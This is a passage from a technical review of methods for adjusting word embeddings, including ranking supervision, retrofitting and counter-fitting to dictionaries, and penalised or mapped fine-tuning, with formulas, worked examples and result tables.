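Supervised training needs correct answers, but nobody has rated the similarity of every pair of words, so Yang and Mao generated the answers automatically from existing embeddings. They used the order of each word's neighbours instead of the cosines, which depend heavily on the settings. For example, GloVe is a method that fits vectors to co-occurrence counts for a whole corpus. The cosine between its vectors for "fish" and "salmon" is 0.66 with 300 dimensions and 0.83 with 50, but "salmon" is the closest word to "fish" in both versions.

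A single embedding would be an unreliable source of similarity rankings. In GloVe, "three" was the 12th closest word to "run", and "instead" was the 30th closest to "paper". The program therefore merges several sources. For a word such as "fish", it works as follows.

1. It takes the 200 closest words from each of several embeddings, which differ in training method, context and corpus.
2. It divides each cosine by the highest cosine that "fish" has in that embedding, so the closest word always scores 1.
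3. It adds WordNet, a large hand-built dictionary that groups synonyms and links related words. Every word that WordNet connects directly with "fish" scores 1.
4. It drops words that fewer than three sources have proposed, averages the scores of the rest and sorts them.

The sorted list is the label for "fish". Training should then reduce the rank loss

J_rank = Σ_v Σ_r (L_r − R_r)²

where v runs over the vocabulary and r over the words on v's list, L_r is the position of r on the list, and R_r is its position in the vectors under training. Gradient descent can't use this loss directly. Positions change in jumps, so a tiny movement of a vector usually leaves them all as they were and the gradient is zero. Yang and Mao replaced the positions with the cosines found at those positions:

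J_sim = Σ_v Σ_r (S_v(L_r) − S_v(R_r))²

Here S_v(n) is the cosine between v and its n-th closest word. Suppose the five closest words to "fish" have cosines of 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, and "trout" is fifth but should be second. Its target cosine is then 0.72, so its error is 0.17 and it adds 0.17², or about 0.03, to the loss.

### Why ordinary gradient descent made the vectors worse

With ordinary gradient descent, the training loss fell, but performance on all the tasks got worse from the start, even for small vectors. Yang and Mao point out that overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data, looks similar but usually appears late in training and in models with many parameters.

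They blame the largest errors. If a word's error is e, the gradient of e² is 2e times the gradient of e, so the pull on the vector grows with the error. The largest errors belong to related words that the embedding placed far away, perhaps because they are rare in the corpus or have several senses. Suppose "trout" has an error of 0.05 and "bass", which can also mean a musical instrument, has an error of 0.50. "Bass" then pulls on "fish" ten times as hard as "trout" does, so "fish" moves towards words about music and away from neighbours that were already right. The loss still falls, because the one large error shrinks by more than the small ones grow.

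Their remedy is to divide each word's contribution by its error:

(1/e) · 2e · ∂e/∂v = 2 · ∂e/∂v

The size of the error cancels out, so every word on the list contributes to the change, whatever its error. The program changes the vector for "fish" by an average of the listed words' vectors, each multiplied by its current cosine with "fish" and by +1 or −1, depending on whether the word should move closer or away. Multiplying by the cosine further weakens the effect of distant words such as "bass". The program also pushes away unlisted words whose cosine with "fish" is higher than random vectors would normally produce.

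Yang and Mao compared the two kinds of update on six embeddings and three tests. Ordinary gradient descent lowered nearly all the scores, while the weighted version generally raised them. This supports their diagnosis that a few large corrections were destroying what the vectors had learned from text, which can also happen when training on task labels.

### Gains from the merged rankings

The table gives results for 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and 50-dimensional Skip-gram vectors. The first three rows show correlations with human ratings, and the others show the share of correct answers.

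| Test | GloVe, before | GloVe, after | Skip-gram, before | Skip-gram, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| MEN | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| YP130 (verbs) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Google analogies | 0.479 | 0.508 | 0.202 | 0.360 |
| Microsoft analogies | 0.665 | 0.685 | 0.286 | 0.451 |
| Sentence completion | 0.335 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Sentence completion means choosing the missing word of a sentence from five candidates. Yang and Mao picked the candidate with the highest average cosine to the sentence's other words, so the test depends more on association than on similarity.

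For sentiment, Yang and Mao put the GloVe vectors into Kim's convolutional network. With frozen vectors, the correction raised accuracy from 0.786 to 0.797 on product reviews (CR) and from 0.749 to 0.761 on film reviews (MR). With fine-tuning, it raised accuracy from 0.774 to 0.791 on CR and from 0.753 to 0.757 on MR. Three of the four gains are within the run-to-run variation that Zhang and Wallace found for this network, and Yang and Mao give only one figure for each condition. Kim's uncorrected CBOW vectors had given higher accuracy than these on both datasets.

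The larger gains on the other tests could come from combining embeddings rather than from changing the goal of training. Most of the labels came from other embeddings, which had also learned from contexts, and combining models often gives a better one because their different errors can cancel out. Yang and Mao describe their method as compressing an ensemble, a group of models that work together, into one embedding. On WordSim-353, the weakest of the six embeddings, HLBL, rose from 0.23 to 0.53, close to the 0.55 at which the best, GloVe, had started. GloVe itself finished above every original embedding, as a combined model can.

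This supports the claim that each kind of context has its own bias, since merging several kinds helped. It is much weaker evidence that predicting contexts is the wrong goal, because nearly all the supervision came from models trained to predict contexts. Yang and Mao don't report results for a version without WordNet or for a plain average of the six rankings, either of which would have helped to separate the explanations.

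The similarity tests also resemble the training signal. The program trains the vectors to rank neighbours by cosine, and WordSim-353 and MEN measure how well cosines rank pairs of words. The gains are real, because the human ratings played no part in training, but one would expect them to be larger on these tests than on sentiment. Yang and Mao also set a separate stopping threshold for each embedding, partly based on its original performance, which may inflate the results slightly. Longer lists of neighbours did not always help. On the verb test, the Skip-gram vectors scored 0.56 with 50 neighbours per word and only 0.45 with 200.

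Merged rankings are unlikely to separate "good" from "bad". If most of the embeddings put the two words close together, the merged list does too, and it doesn't mark them as opposites.

### Retrofitting to synonyms

A dictionary can supply information that does not come from contexts at all. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, moved the vectors of related words closer together while keeping each near its original position. They minimised

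Ψ = Σ_i [ α_i |q_i − q̂_i|² + Σ_j β_ij |q_i − q_j|² ]

where q̂_i is the original vector of word i, q_i is its new vector, and j runs over the words that the dictionary links with i. Setting the gradient for one word to zero, with the others held fixed, gives the update

q_i = (α_i q̂_i + Σ_j β_ij q_j) / (α_i + Σ_j β_ij)

They set α_i to 1 and β_ij to one divided by the number of linked words, which puts the new vector halfway between the original vector and the average of the linked words' vectors.

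Suppose "good" is at (1, 0.1) and "bad" is at (1, 0), and the dictionary links "good" with "decent" at (0.8, 0.5) and "fine" at (0.6, 0.7). The average of the two synonyms is (0.7, 0.6), so "good" moves halfway there, to (0.85, 0.35). Its cosine with "bad" falls from 0.995 to 0.92. This fall is a side effect, since the objective has no term for opposites. If "decent" and "fine" had also been close to "bad", "good" would have stayed close to it. The program goes through the vocabulary this way about ten times, which takes about five seconds for 100,000 words.

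The choice of dictionary matters a lot. PPDB, the Paraphrase Database, is an automatically built collection that treats two English words as paraphrases if translators use the same foreign word for both, as with "jailed" and "imprisoned". FrameNet groups words by the kind of situation they describe, and puts "push" and "growth" together. The table shows the effect on Skip-gram vectors trained on Google News, with the MEN correlation multiplied by 100 and the other figures given as percentages.

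| Dictionary | MEN | Synonym questions | Grammatical analogies | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 85.3 | 73.9 | 81.2 |
| PPDB | 73.2 | 96.0 | 71.6 | 82.1 |
| WordNet, synonyms only | 68.5 | 94.6 | 60.3 | 81.9 |
| WordNet, broader and narrower terms too | 70.3 | 94.6 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| FrameNet | 64.6 | 86.6 | 66.6 | 81.7 |

Scores rose most on the synonym questions, as expected from training on synonyms, but the test has only 80 questions, so a gain of 10.7 points is eight or nine more correct answers. Scores on grammatical analogies fell, and fell sharply with WordNet. Pulling forms such as "walking" and "walked" towards their own synonyms probably disturbs the constant vector difference that analogies rely on. Faruqui and colleagues likewise attribute the losses to adding information about meaning when the test measures grammar.

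On film reviews, where a simple classifier used the average of the word vectors, the effect of retrofitting ranged from −0.3 to 1.6 points across four sets of vectors and four dictionaries. In *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets*, Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2017) tested whether such gains carry over to other texts. They used PPDB and the same kind of classifier on six datasets, including hotel reviews, YouTube comments and tweets. With the Google News vectors, retrofitting again added 0.9 points on the two-class film reviews, but accuracy on tweets fell from 63.6% to 61.8%. The average over all six datasets was 64.4% with retrofitting and 64.6% without it. Retrofitting raised the average by up to two points for vectors of 50, 100, 200 and 600 numbers, but the best of these averages, 65.0%, only equalled that of a classifier that used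 word counts instead of vectors.

Barnes and colleagues also tried retrofitting to lists of positive and negative words, but this did more harm than good. They think pulling every word towards one of two centres destroyed too much other information.

### Counter-fitting to antonyms

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, added the missing instruction about opposites. They measure distance as d = 1 − cos, so that it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Their loss has three parts with equal weight:

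- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d)
- for each pair of synonyms, d
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours originally, max(0, d − d⁰), where d⁰ is their original distance

The antonym part pushes the vectors of two antonyms apart until they are at right angles. The last part moves a word's original neighbours along with it, if their original cosine similarity to the word was about 0.8 or more.

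In an example update, "expensive" starts at (1, 0) and "cheap" starts at (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6, so the antonym part of the loss is also 0.6.

1. For vectors u and w of length 1, the gradient of the cosine with respect to u is w − cos(u, w) · u. This gives (0, 0.8) for "expensive" and (0.64, −0.48) for "cheap".
2. With a learning rate of 0.25, the program subtracts a quarter of each gradient. "Expensive" moves to (1, −0.2) and "cheap" to (0.44, 0.92).
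3. The new cosine is 0.256/1.04, or about 0.25.
4. If "pricey" was a close neighbour of "expensive", the distance between them has probably grown, and the last part of the loss now pulls them back together.

The dictionaries supplied 31,828 synonym pairs, all from PPDB, and 12,802 antonym pairs from WordNet and PPDB. The whole run took less than two minutes on a laptop. The table shows how the nearest neighbours of three words changed in GloVe vectors.

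| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The first two rows are clear improvements. In the third, associated words such as "London" and "BBC" have replaced "American" and "Australian", which are the same kind of word as "British". This is probably because the researchers treated PPDB's "exclusion" pairs as antonyms, and these can include words that are mutually exclusive but not opposites.

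On SimLex-999, which measures similarity rather than association, GloVe's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 after retrofitting to PPDB. Antonyms helped more than synonyms, with WordNet's antonyms alone raising the score to 0.52 and PPDB's synonyms alone raising it to 0.46. Using both gave 0.58, and adding PPDB's antonyms did not improve the score.

Some SimLex-999 pairs are in the dictionaries, so part of the gain could come from looking up the answers. Mrkšić and colleagues checked this by examining 17 pairs that Paragram, a set of vectors trained on paraphrases, had badly misranked. Counter-fitting corrected eight of them, and five of those eight, including the pair "cat" and "lion", were in neither dictionary, so the corrections spread to other words to some extent. Counter-fitting also raised Paragram's SimLex-999 score from 0.69 to 0.74, but this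 is not a fair record because Paragram's makers had tuned it on SimLex-999.

The task was dialogue state tracking, in which a program works out what a user wants from a conversation, such as a cheap restaurant in the north of town. The tracker recognised only exact words, so the researchers used the vectors to compile a list of rephrasings for each option. Confusing antonyms does damage here, because a list for "expensive" that contains "inexpensive" leads to the wrong restaurant. The researchers also treated the system's options as antonyms of each other, so that the vectors for "Chinese" and "Indian" moved apart.

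| Source of the rephrasings | Restaurants | Tourist information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 60.5 |
| GloVe | 72.5 | 60.9 |
| GloVe, counter-fitted | 73.4 | 62.8 |

Counter-fitting added 0.9 points for restaurants and 1.9 for tourist information. For restaurants, the uncorrected vectors had already supplied most of the benefit.

### A dictionary without any text

Counter-fitting moves a pair of words without regard to where other words are. In 2017 several of the same researchers replaced it with Attract-Repel, which compares each pair with other words. Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, give the following loss for synonyms x and y, with all vectors scaled to length 1:

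max(0, 0.6 + x · t − x · y) + max(0, 0.6 + y · s − x · y)

Here t and s are the closest words to x and y among the other words in the same batch of training pairs. Training pulls synonyms x and y together until their cosine exceeds x's cosine with t and y's cosine with s by 0.6. It pushes antonyms apart until they are at least as far from each other as each is from the most distant word in the batch. Another term keeps every vector near its original position. On a re-rated version of SimLex-999, GloVe scored 0.32 without correction, 0.50 with counter-fitting and 0.65 with Attract-Repel, with both methods using the same English dictionaries.

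They also ran Attract-Repel on random vectors, which contain no information from text, and the SimLex-999 score rose from 0.01 to 0.54. Skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia scored 0.32 before correction and 0.61 after it. Dictionary pairs alone thus did much better on this test than Skip-gram alone, and starting from Skip-gram instead of random vectors added only 0.07, so a high SimLex-999 score after this kind of correction is mostly evidence of a good dictionary.

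The gain in dialogue tracking was again smaller, from 77.6% accuracy with ordinary vectors to 80.9% with corrected ones. Adding dictionary pairs from other languages raised the SimLex-999 score from 0.65 to 0.71 but did not improve tracking accuracy, which was 80.3%. An older set of bilingual vectors scored only 0.32 on SimLex-999 but reached 81.6% in tracking, the best result for English vectors in the comparison of single-language trackers. Mrkšić and colleagues concluded that large gains on SimLex-999 do not always bring large gains on downstream tasks.

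This tracker keeps its word vectors frozen so that it can handle words missing from its training dialogues. If it has learned about "cheap" and a user types "affordable", which the dialogues didn't include, it can recognise the request only because the two vectors are close. A dictionary that contains both words can correct both vectors, whereas fine-tuning on the dialogues can correct only the one for "cheap".

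### Words the dictionary lacks

Most words do not appear in the dictionary pairs. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2018), in *Post-Specialisation*, found that the pairs used for Attract-Repel covered only 16.6% of the vocabulary of a standard set of Skip-gram vectors, but 93.7% of the words in SimLex-999. SimLex-999 scores are therefore a misleading measure of how much a dictionary improves the vocabulary as a whole.

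Their solution uses the corrected words as training examples. Attract-Repel first moves the vectors of the words in the dictionary. A neural network f with five hidden layers then learns to predict each word's corrected vector from its original one, and the program applies f to all the remaining words. Even if no dictionary pair contained "affordable", f would produce a corrected vector for it.

To test f, they removed every dictionary pair with a word from SimLex-999 or SimVerb-3500. Attract-Repel alone could then not change the test words' vectors, so GloVe's score on SimLex-999 stayed at 0.408. Adding f raised the score to 0.603. Because f takes only a word's original vector as input, it cannot add facts about an individual word that the vector lacks. Much of the information about similarity must have been in the GloVe vectors already, but other information outweighed it in the cosine.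 Even a linear version of f, which can only reweight and mix the numbers in a vector, reached 0.548.

With the full dictionaries, the GloVe results were as follows.

| Test | Original vectors | Dictionary words corrected | All words corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.408 | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| Dialogue tracking | 79.7% | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| Text simplification | 66.0% | 67.6% | 72.3% |

Text simplification means replacing a difficult word with an easier one of the same meaning, such as "automobile" with "car" but not with "driver". Skip-gram vectors gained even more on this task, rising from 56.0% to 64.4% when only the dictionary words were corrected and to 70.9% when all words were. Correction probably helped much more here than in sentiment classification because the system finds its candidates directly by cosine similarity, with no trained classifier to pick out the useful part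 of each vector.

Glavaš and Vulić (2018), in *Explicit Retrofitting of Distributional Word Vectors*, trained a network directly on the dictionary pairs, without first correcting individual words. The network learns one rule for the whole vocabulary. It is trained to give synonyms a distance of 0 and antonyms a distance of 2, the largest possible, and to keep other pairs at their original distance. The dictionaries had about 1.4 million pairs but only 57,320 different words, so a longer list of pairs may add little coverage. *Adversarial Propagation and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization* (2018) extends the approach to languages that have no such dictionary by transferring the correction from a language that has one.

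The same pairs can also correct newer models. In *LEXFIT*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2021) removed the pairs used in the similarity and relation tests, fine-tuned BERT on the rest, and then extracted one vector for each word. FastText vectors had a correlation of 0.442 with English similarity ratings, and the best vectors from unaltered BERT had a correlation of 0.518. The fine-tuned models did better than both kinds of vector on four types of task, including text simplification and telling synonyms from antonyms. Vulić and colleagues think the dictionary mainly exposes knowledge that BERT had already learned from text, much as f did with GloVe.

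## When fine-tuning word vectors lowers accuracy

In sentiment classification, fine-tuning word vectors usually raised accuracy a little or made no clear difference. On other tasks, it can noticeably hurt performance. In one reading comprehension test, a system scored 77.33 with frozen vectors and 74.35 with fine-tuned ones.

Fine-tuning word vectors can lower accuracy for two likely reasons. Labelled datasets are far smaller than the corpora used to pretrain the vectors, so fine-tuning can overfit and erase information about general usage. Fine-tuning also changes only the vectors of words in the labelled examples. The classifier adapts to those changes, which can make it less accurate on words whose vectors stayed the same.

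### A fixed vector and a penalised change

The reading-comprehension scores come from Zhang, Wu and Dou (2019), who proposed a compromise in *Delta Embedding Learning*. They keep each pretrained vector fixed and add a learned change to it:

v_i = v_i⁰ + δ_i

Here v_i⁰ is the pretrained vector of word i, and δ_i is the change, or delta. The task model receives the sum, and training reduces the loss

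L = L_task + c Σ_i |δ_i|, where |δ_i| = √(δ_i1² + δ_i2² + … + δ_id²)

L_task is the usual loss for the task, and the second term is c times the total distance the word vectors have moved. Setting c to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large c effectively freezes the vectors.

The penalty adds up the straight-line distance each word vector moves from its original position. This keeps each word near where it started, whatever direction it moves in. Because the distances are not squared before they are added, most words stay exactly where they were.

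Most words don't move because the penalty pulls every moved word back with the same strength, c, however small the change is. The gradient of |δ_i| is δ_i/|δ_i|, which has length 1, so a word leaves its starting point only if the task's gradient for it is longer than c. The squared penalty that Labutov and Lipson used has the gradient 2λδ_i, which shrinks to zero near the starting point, so every word in the labelled data can move a little.

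Suppose that moving a word by a distance d changes the task loss by −gd + d²/2, where g is 0.5 for "fun" and 0.05 for "table". With a penalty of cd, the best distance is g − c, or zero if that is negative, so when c = 0.1, "fun" moves by 0.4 and "table" does not move. A squared penalty of λd² with λ = 0.125 also moves "fun" by 0.4, but it moves "table" by 0.04. One such small movement is harmless, but a vocabulary has thousands of words like "table", and moving them all makes it much easier for the model to overfit.

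### Reading comprehension, inference and film reviews

Zhang and colleagues compared the three ways of using 100-dimensional GloVe vectors on three tasks. The first was sorting film reviews into two classes, for which they used Kim's type of convolutional network and the rt-polarity dataset, which Kim calls MR. The second was reading comprehension on SQuAD, where a system has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. The F1 score measures how much the words in the system's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The third was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the inference model only on fiction and tested it on fiction and other texts, including a separate dataset called SNLI.

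| Vectors | Reviews, two classes | Reviews, five classes | SQuAD (F1) | Inference, fiction | Inference, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 78.61 | 68.43 | 74.35 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Frozen | 76.66 | 66.72 | 77.33 | 69.5 | 59.7 |
| Penalised, c = 10⁻³ | 76.17 | 67.01 | 77.56 | 69.5 | 60.2 |
| Penalised, c = 10⁻⁴ | 79.30 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 71.5 | 60.6 |
| Penalised, c = 10⁻⁵ | 78.71 | 68.96 | 76.31 | 70.9 | 59.7 |

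Full fine-tuning scored almost two points higher than freezing the vectors on both sets of film reviews, but lower on reading and inference. With c = 10⁻⁴, the penalised vectors scored higher than frozen ones in every case, and higher than fully fine-tuned ones on all but the five-class reviews.

The advantage depends on the strength of the penalty, c. With c = 10⁻³, the method scores below frozen vectors on the two-class reviews, and with c = 10⁻⁵ it scores a point below them on SQuAD. Zhang and colleagues think their method removes the need to decide whether to freeze the vectors, since 10⁻⁴ works well for most tasks. But the best value differs between the two sets of film reviews, so someone who wants the best score still has to try several.

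Some of the differences are too small to trust. A very strong penalty should give the same result as freezing, so the drop to 76.17 on the two-class reviews, half a point below the frozen score, may well be chance. The method's lead over full fine-tuning on that dataset is only 0.69 points, well within the run-to-run variation that Zhang and Wallace found for Kim's network. The SQuAD result is more convincing because the gap between penalised and fully fine-tuned vectors is 3.8 points, on a benchmark with about 10,000 development questions.

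In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and Wu (2018) suggest why the tasks differ. A sentiment classifier mainly has to learn whether a limited set of words is positive or negative, and frozen vectors limit its accuracy. Reading comprehension and inference depend on many more words, and the labelled data contain too little information about most of them to improve their vectors.

An older experiment found no benefit from holding vectors near their original positions. In *A Comparative Study on Regularization Strategies for Embedding-based Neural Networks*, Peng, Mou and colleagues (2015) tested Labutov and Lipson's squared penalty on two tasks. It did not improve the classification of relations between nouns. It added 0.44 points on five-grade film reviews, but the standard deviation between runs without any penalty was 2.85. Very strong penalties made both models worse, so freezing the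 vectors was also a poor choice.

Pulling the vectors towards zero instead of towards their pretrained positions helped much more with the noun relations. When Peng and colleagues did this, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.9%, and a similar penalty on the network's other weights took it to 64.0%. Overfitting was therefore a serious problem on this task, but loss of the pretrained information does not seem to have been the reason. The squared penalty may also have failed because it lets every word drift, but this is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with their own penalty.

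### The words that moved

Because the change to each word is a separate vector, its length shows how much the task altered that word. These are some of the words with the longest changes:

| Task | Words |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | neither, still, unexpected, nor, bore, lacking, worst |
| Reading comprehension | why, another, what, along, called, whose |
| Inference | not, the, even, I, nothing, because |

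It makes sense that many of these words moved far. "Bore" and "worst" express opinions, "why" and "whose" show what kind of answer a question needs, and "called" often stands next to a name that could be the answer. Negation words such as "not" and "nothing" matter for inference because they can turn agreement into contradiction. It is harder to see why "the" moved so far.

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) had made a similar selection by hand. Its SQuAD system fine-tuned only the vectors of the 1,000 most frequent question words and froze the rest, because words such as "what", "how" and "many" could be crucial for finding an answer. The penalty selects some of the same words automatically.

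The neighbours of "not" changed in much the same way as those of "n't" in Kim's network. Before training, its nearest neighbours with a positive or negative sense included "good", "always", "clearly", "definitely", "well" and "able". Afterwards, "sure" was the only positive one, and the negative ones also included "bad", "lack", "unable", "nobody" and "impossible".

Scores on tests of the vectors themselves changed very little. Zhang and colleagues compared the SQuAD system's vectors with human ratings on 13 sets of word pairs. Fine-tuning with the penalty set to c = 10⁻⁴ raised the correlations on 12 of the sets, but by at most 0.013. Full fine-tuning raised seven and lowered six, by at most 0.015 either way. On QVEC, which measures how well vectors match hand-annotated linguistic features, the original vectors scored 0.37536, the penalised vectors 0.37543 and the fully fine-tuned vectors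 0.37267.

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that their method adds information without "forgetting", the loss of what a model learned earlier. The scores are consistent with this, but they also show little forgetting under full fine-tuning, which lowered the SQuAD score by three points. Forgetting general word meanings therefore probably doesn't explain most of that drop, unless these tests are too coarse to detect it. Overfitting and the treatment of words outside the training data are more plausible explanations.

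### Words without labelled examples

With or without a penalty, a word that is missing from the labelled data keeps its old vector. In the earlier example with two numbers per word, one step of fine-tuning moved "good" from (1, 0.1) to about (1, 0.575) and "bad" from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5). A third word, "dreadful", starts at (1, 0.05) and stays there because it occurs in no labelled review.

1. Before fine-tuning, the cosine of "dreadful" is about 0.999 with both "good" and "bad".
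2. Afterwards it is about 0.89 with "good" and 0.87 with "bad". "Dreadful" has stayed where it was, but "bad" has ended up slightly further from it than "good" has.
3. The classifier's weights are (0, 1), so the dot product for "dreadful" is 0.05 and the probability that it is positive is 0.51. The classifier calls it positive.

The classifier had no way to classify "dreadful" even before fine-tuning, because its vector lay exactly halfway between the other two. The damage from fine-tuning is clearer for a word such as "awful" if it starts at (1, 0), the same place as "bad". With frozen vectors and the weights (−1, 20), the classifier gives both words a probability of 0.27 and correctly calls both negative. After fine-tuning, "bad" is at (1, −0.5) and gets 0.38, but "awful" is still at (1, 0) and gets 0.50. The classifier could apply what it had learned about "bad" to "awful" when they had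 the same vector, but fine-tuning moved only "bad".

Many systems give all unfamiliar words one shared "unknown" vector, which loses the differences between them. *A Comparative Study of Word Embeddings for Reading Comprehension* (Dhingra, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared this with giving each unfamiliar word its own pretrained vector, or a random one if it had none. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 3 points on questions about news and 11 points on questions about children's books. About 20% of the correct answers in the children's book test never occurred in the training data, compared with about 1.5% for news. The shared vector did particularly badly on the books. Even a random vector was better, because it lets a system recognise the same name in the question and the text.

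### Predicting where an unseen word would have moved

If "bad" moved down during training, a word that started near "bad" would probably have moved down too if it had been in the training data. Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues (2015) used this idea in *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces* to correct the vectors of unseen words for a parser that fine-tunes GloVe vectors.

1. The parser trains on labelled sentences as usual. This gives every word in them an old vector and a fine-tuned one.
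2. A small neural network G learns to predict the fine-tuned vector from the old one. It computes G(v) = W₂ h(W₁v + b₁) + b₂, where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned and h cuts off values below −1 and above 1.
3. When the parser meets an unseen word, it uses G(v) in place of the word's old vector v. Everything else in the parser stays the same.

The loss for G is a weighted sum of the absolute and squared differences between G's prediction and the fine-tuned vector. The researchers chose the weights separately for each kind of text.

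In the example, a straight-line map that fits "good" and "bad" multiplies the second number of each vector by 10.75 and subtracts 0.5. It moves "awful" to (1, −0.5), the new position of "bad", which corrects the error. It moves "dreadful" to (1, 0.0375), which the classifier still classifies as positive, because the map can't add information that the original vector lacks.

The table gives the results. The parsing figures are the percentage of words that the parser attached to the right word in the sentence.

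| Test | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, *Wall Street Journal* | 91.85 | 92.21 |
| Parsing, five kinds of web text | 84.22 | 84.84 |
| Parsing, web sentences with unseen words | 82.06 | 83.20 |
| Sentiment, five grades | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| Sentiment, two classes | 85.7 | 86.1 |

The parser was trained on news, so web text had more unseen words (7% to 11% of its vocabulary) than the *Wall Street Journal* did (less than 3%). As expected, the gain was larger on web text, and larger still in sentences that contained unseen words. Part of the gain on web text may come from fitting the map to each kind of web text.

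The sentiment results are only indirect evidence about the map. Madhyastha and colleagues changed only the parser, and the sentiment network reads each sentence in the order given by its parse. The gains therefore come from better parses and don't show that the map would place "dreadful" correctly for a sentiment classifier. The two-class gain is about seven of 1,821 sentences.

The map also helped with words that had very few labelled examples. On the development data for web text, the parser scored 84.11 without the map and 84.97 when the map supplied vectors for all words seen fewer than three times. When the map replaced the vectors of all words, the score fell to 84.14. For common words, the fine-tuned vectors evidently contain useful details that a general rule can't reproduce. A simpler method from the same year, which shifts an unseen word's vector by a weighted average of the shifts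 of its three nearest neighbours, scored 84.54.

The map can help or hurt the parsing of individual sentences. It placed the unseen word "attempted" near "attempting" and "tried", and the parser then analysed the sentence correctly. But it placed "google" near "damned", "look" and "hash", apparently as if the noun were a verb, and the parser then made errors in a sentence it had previously got right.

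Vulić and colleagues later used the same approach to extend dictionary corrections to other words. *Domain Lexical Knowledge-based Word Embedding Learning for Text Classification under Small Data* (Zhu and Mao, 2025) combines it with word lists for each task, such as positive and negative words. A network learns from the lists to move words of the same class together and words of different classes apart, and it can then process any word with a pretrained vector. The classifier receives the original and new vectors side by side, so nothing in the original is lost. The table shows accuracy with GloVe vectors and a network that processes sentences word by word.

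| Dataset | 20% of the training data: before, after | All training data: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 69.3, 71.5 | 78.5, 79.2 |
| Seven emotions | 32.4, 42.4 | 68.7, 70.7 |
| Types of question | 77.4, 84.2 | 86.8, 90.4 |

The gains are largest when labelled examples are scarce, which is also when more test words are likely to be unfamiliar. Both the lists and the map contribute to the gains. Zhu and Mao collected the lists automatically and report some overlap between the lists for different classes.

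### Text from another domain

In a new kind of text, words the system has seen can cause problems as well as unseen ones, because they may be used differently there and fine-tuning has fitted their vectors to the old texts. Qu, Ferraro and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data Small Data, In Domain Out-of Domain, Known Word Unknown Word*, tested this on four tasks in which a program labels the words of a sentence: part-of-speech tagging, chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases), named entity recognition and finding fixed expressions of several words. They compared CBOW, Skip-gram, GloVe and an older set of vectors, each both frozen and fine-tuned, as well as Brown clusters, an older method that sorts words into groups instead of giving them vectors.

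The table shows the best method for test texts of the same kind as the training texts and for texts of another kind. Scores are accuracy for tagging and F1 for the other tasks.

| Task | Same kind of text | Another kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Skip-gram, fine-tuned: 95.9% | Skip-gram, frozen: 91.0% |
| Chunking | Brown clusters: 93.8% | GloVe, frozen: 67.6% |
| Named entities | Skip-gram, frozen: 86.8% | Skip-gram, frozen: 73.6% |
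| Fixed expressions | CBOW, fine-tuned: 65.4% | no test |

Fine-tuned vectors did better than frozen ones on two of the four tests on familiar text and none of the three on unfamiliar text. Frozen vectors were also better on words missing from the training data. Qu and colleagues conclude against fine-tuning the vectors in a system meant for several domains. But they describe the overall differences as marginal, so the choice matters less here than it did on SQuAD.

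The quality of the starting vectors also mattered. With frozen vectors, GloVe was clearly worse than Skip-gram at tagging and named-entity recognition, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning Skip-gram lowered its score on the test data, even though it raised the score on the development data by 1%. This is consistent with overfitting, and a developer who looks only at development scores could choose the wrong setting.

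Qu and colleagues also plotted how words moved during fine-tuning. In the named-entity task, words of one kind, such as the names of countries, moved in roughly the same direction. In chunking, even the days of the week moved in very different directions. Fine-tuning is likely to preserve the groups in the original vectors when similar words get similar labels, but it seems to have scattered them in chunking. A map like that of Madhyastha and colleagues should work better when the groups are preserved, because it relies on neighbours moving together.

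### When to freeze, fine-tune or restrain the vectors

Zhang and Wu describe a common rule that word vectors should be frozen when labels are scarce, fine-tuned when there are a moderate number, and learned from scratch when there are millions. Their own results don't fit it well. SQuAD has 87,599 training questions, roughly ten times the number of labelled sentences in the two-class film reviews, yet fine-tuning hurt on SQuAD and helped on the reviews. How many different words a task depends on, and how well the labelled data cover them, seems to matter more than the number of labelled examples.

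Full fine-tuning did best when a limited set of words decided the answer and the test texts resembled the training texts, or when the starting vectors were poor or missing, as with the tweets that Mandelbaum and Shalev sorted by author. Recent models still gain from fine-tuning on sentiment, but how much depends on the classifier used with the frozen model. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), a simple classifier on top of a frozen language model scored 86.3% on the MR film reviews, and full fine-tuning scored 91.3%. A more elaborate classifier on the same frozen model also reached 91.3%, so the frozen model already contained the information that the simple classifier had failed to extract.

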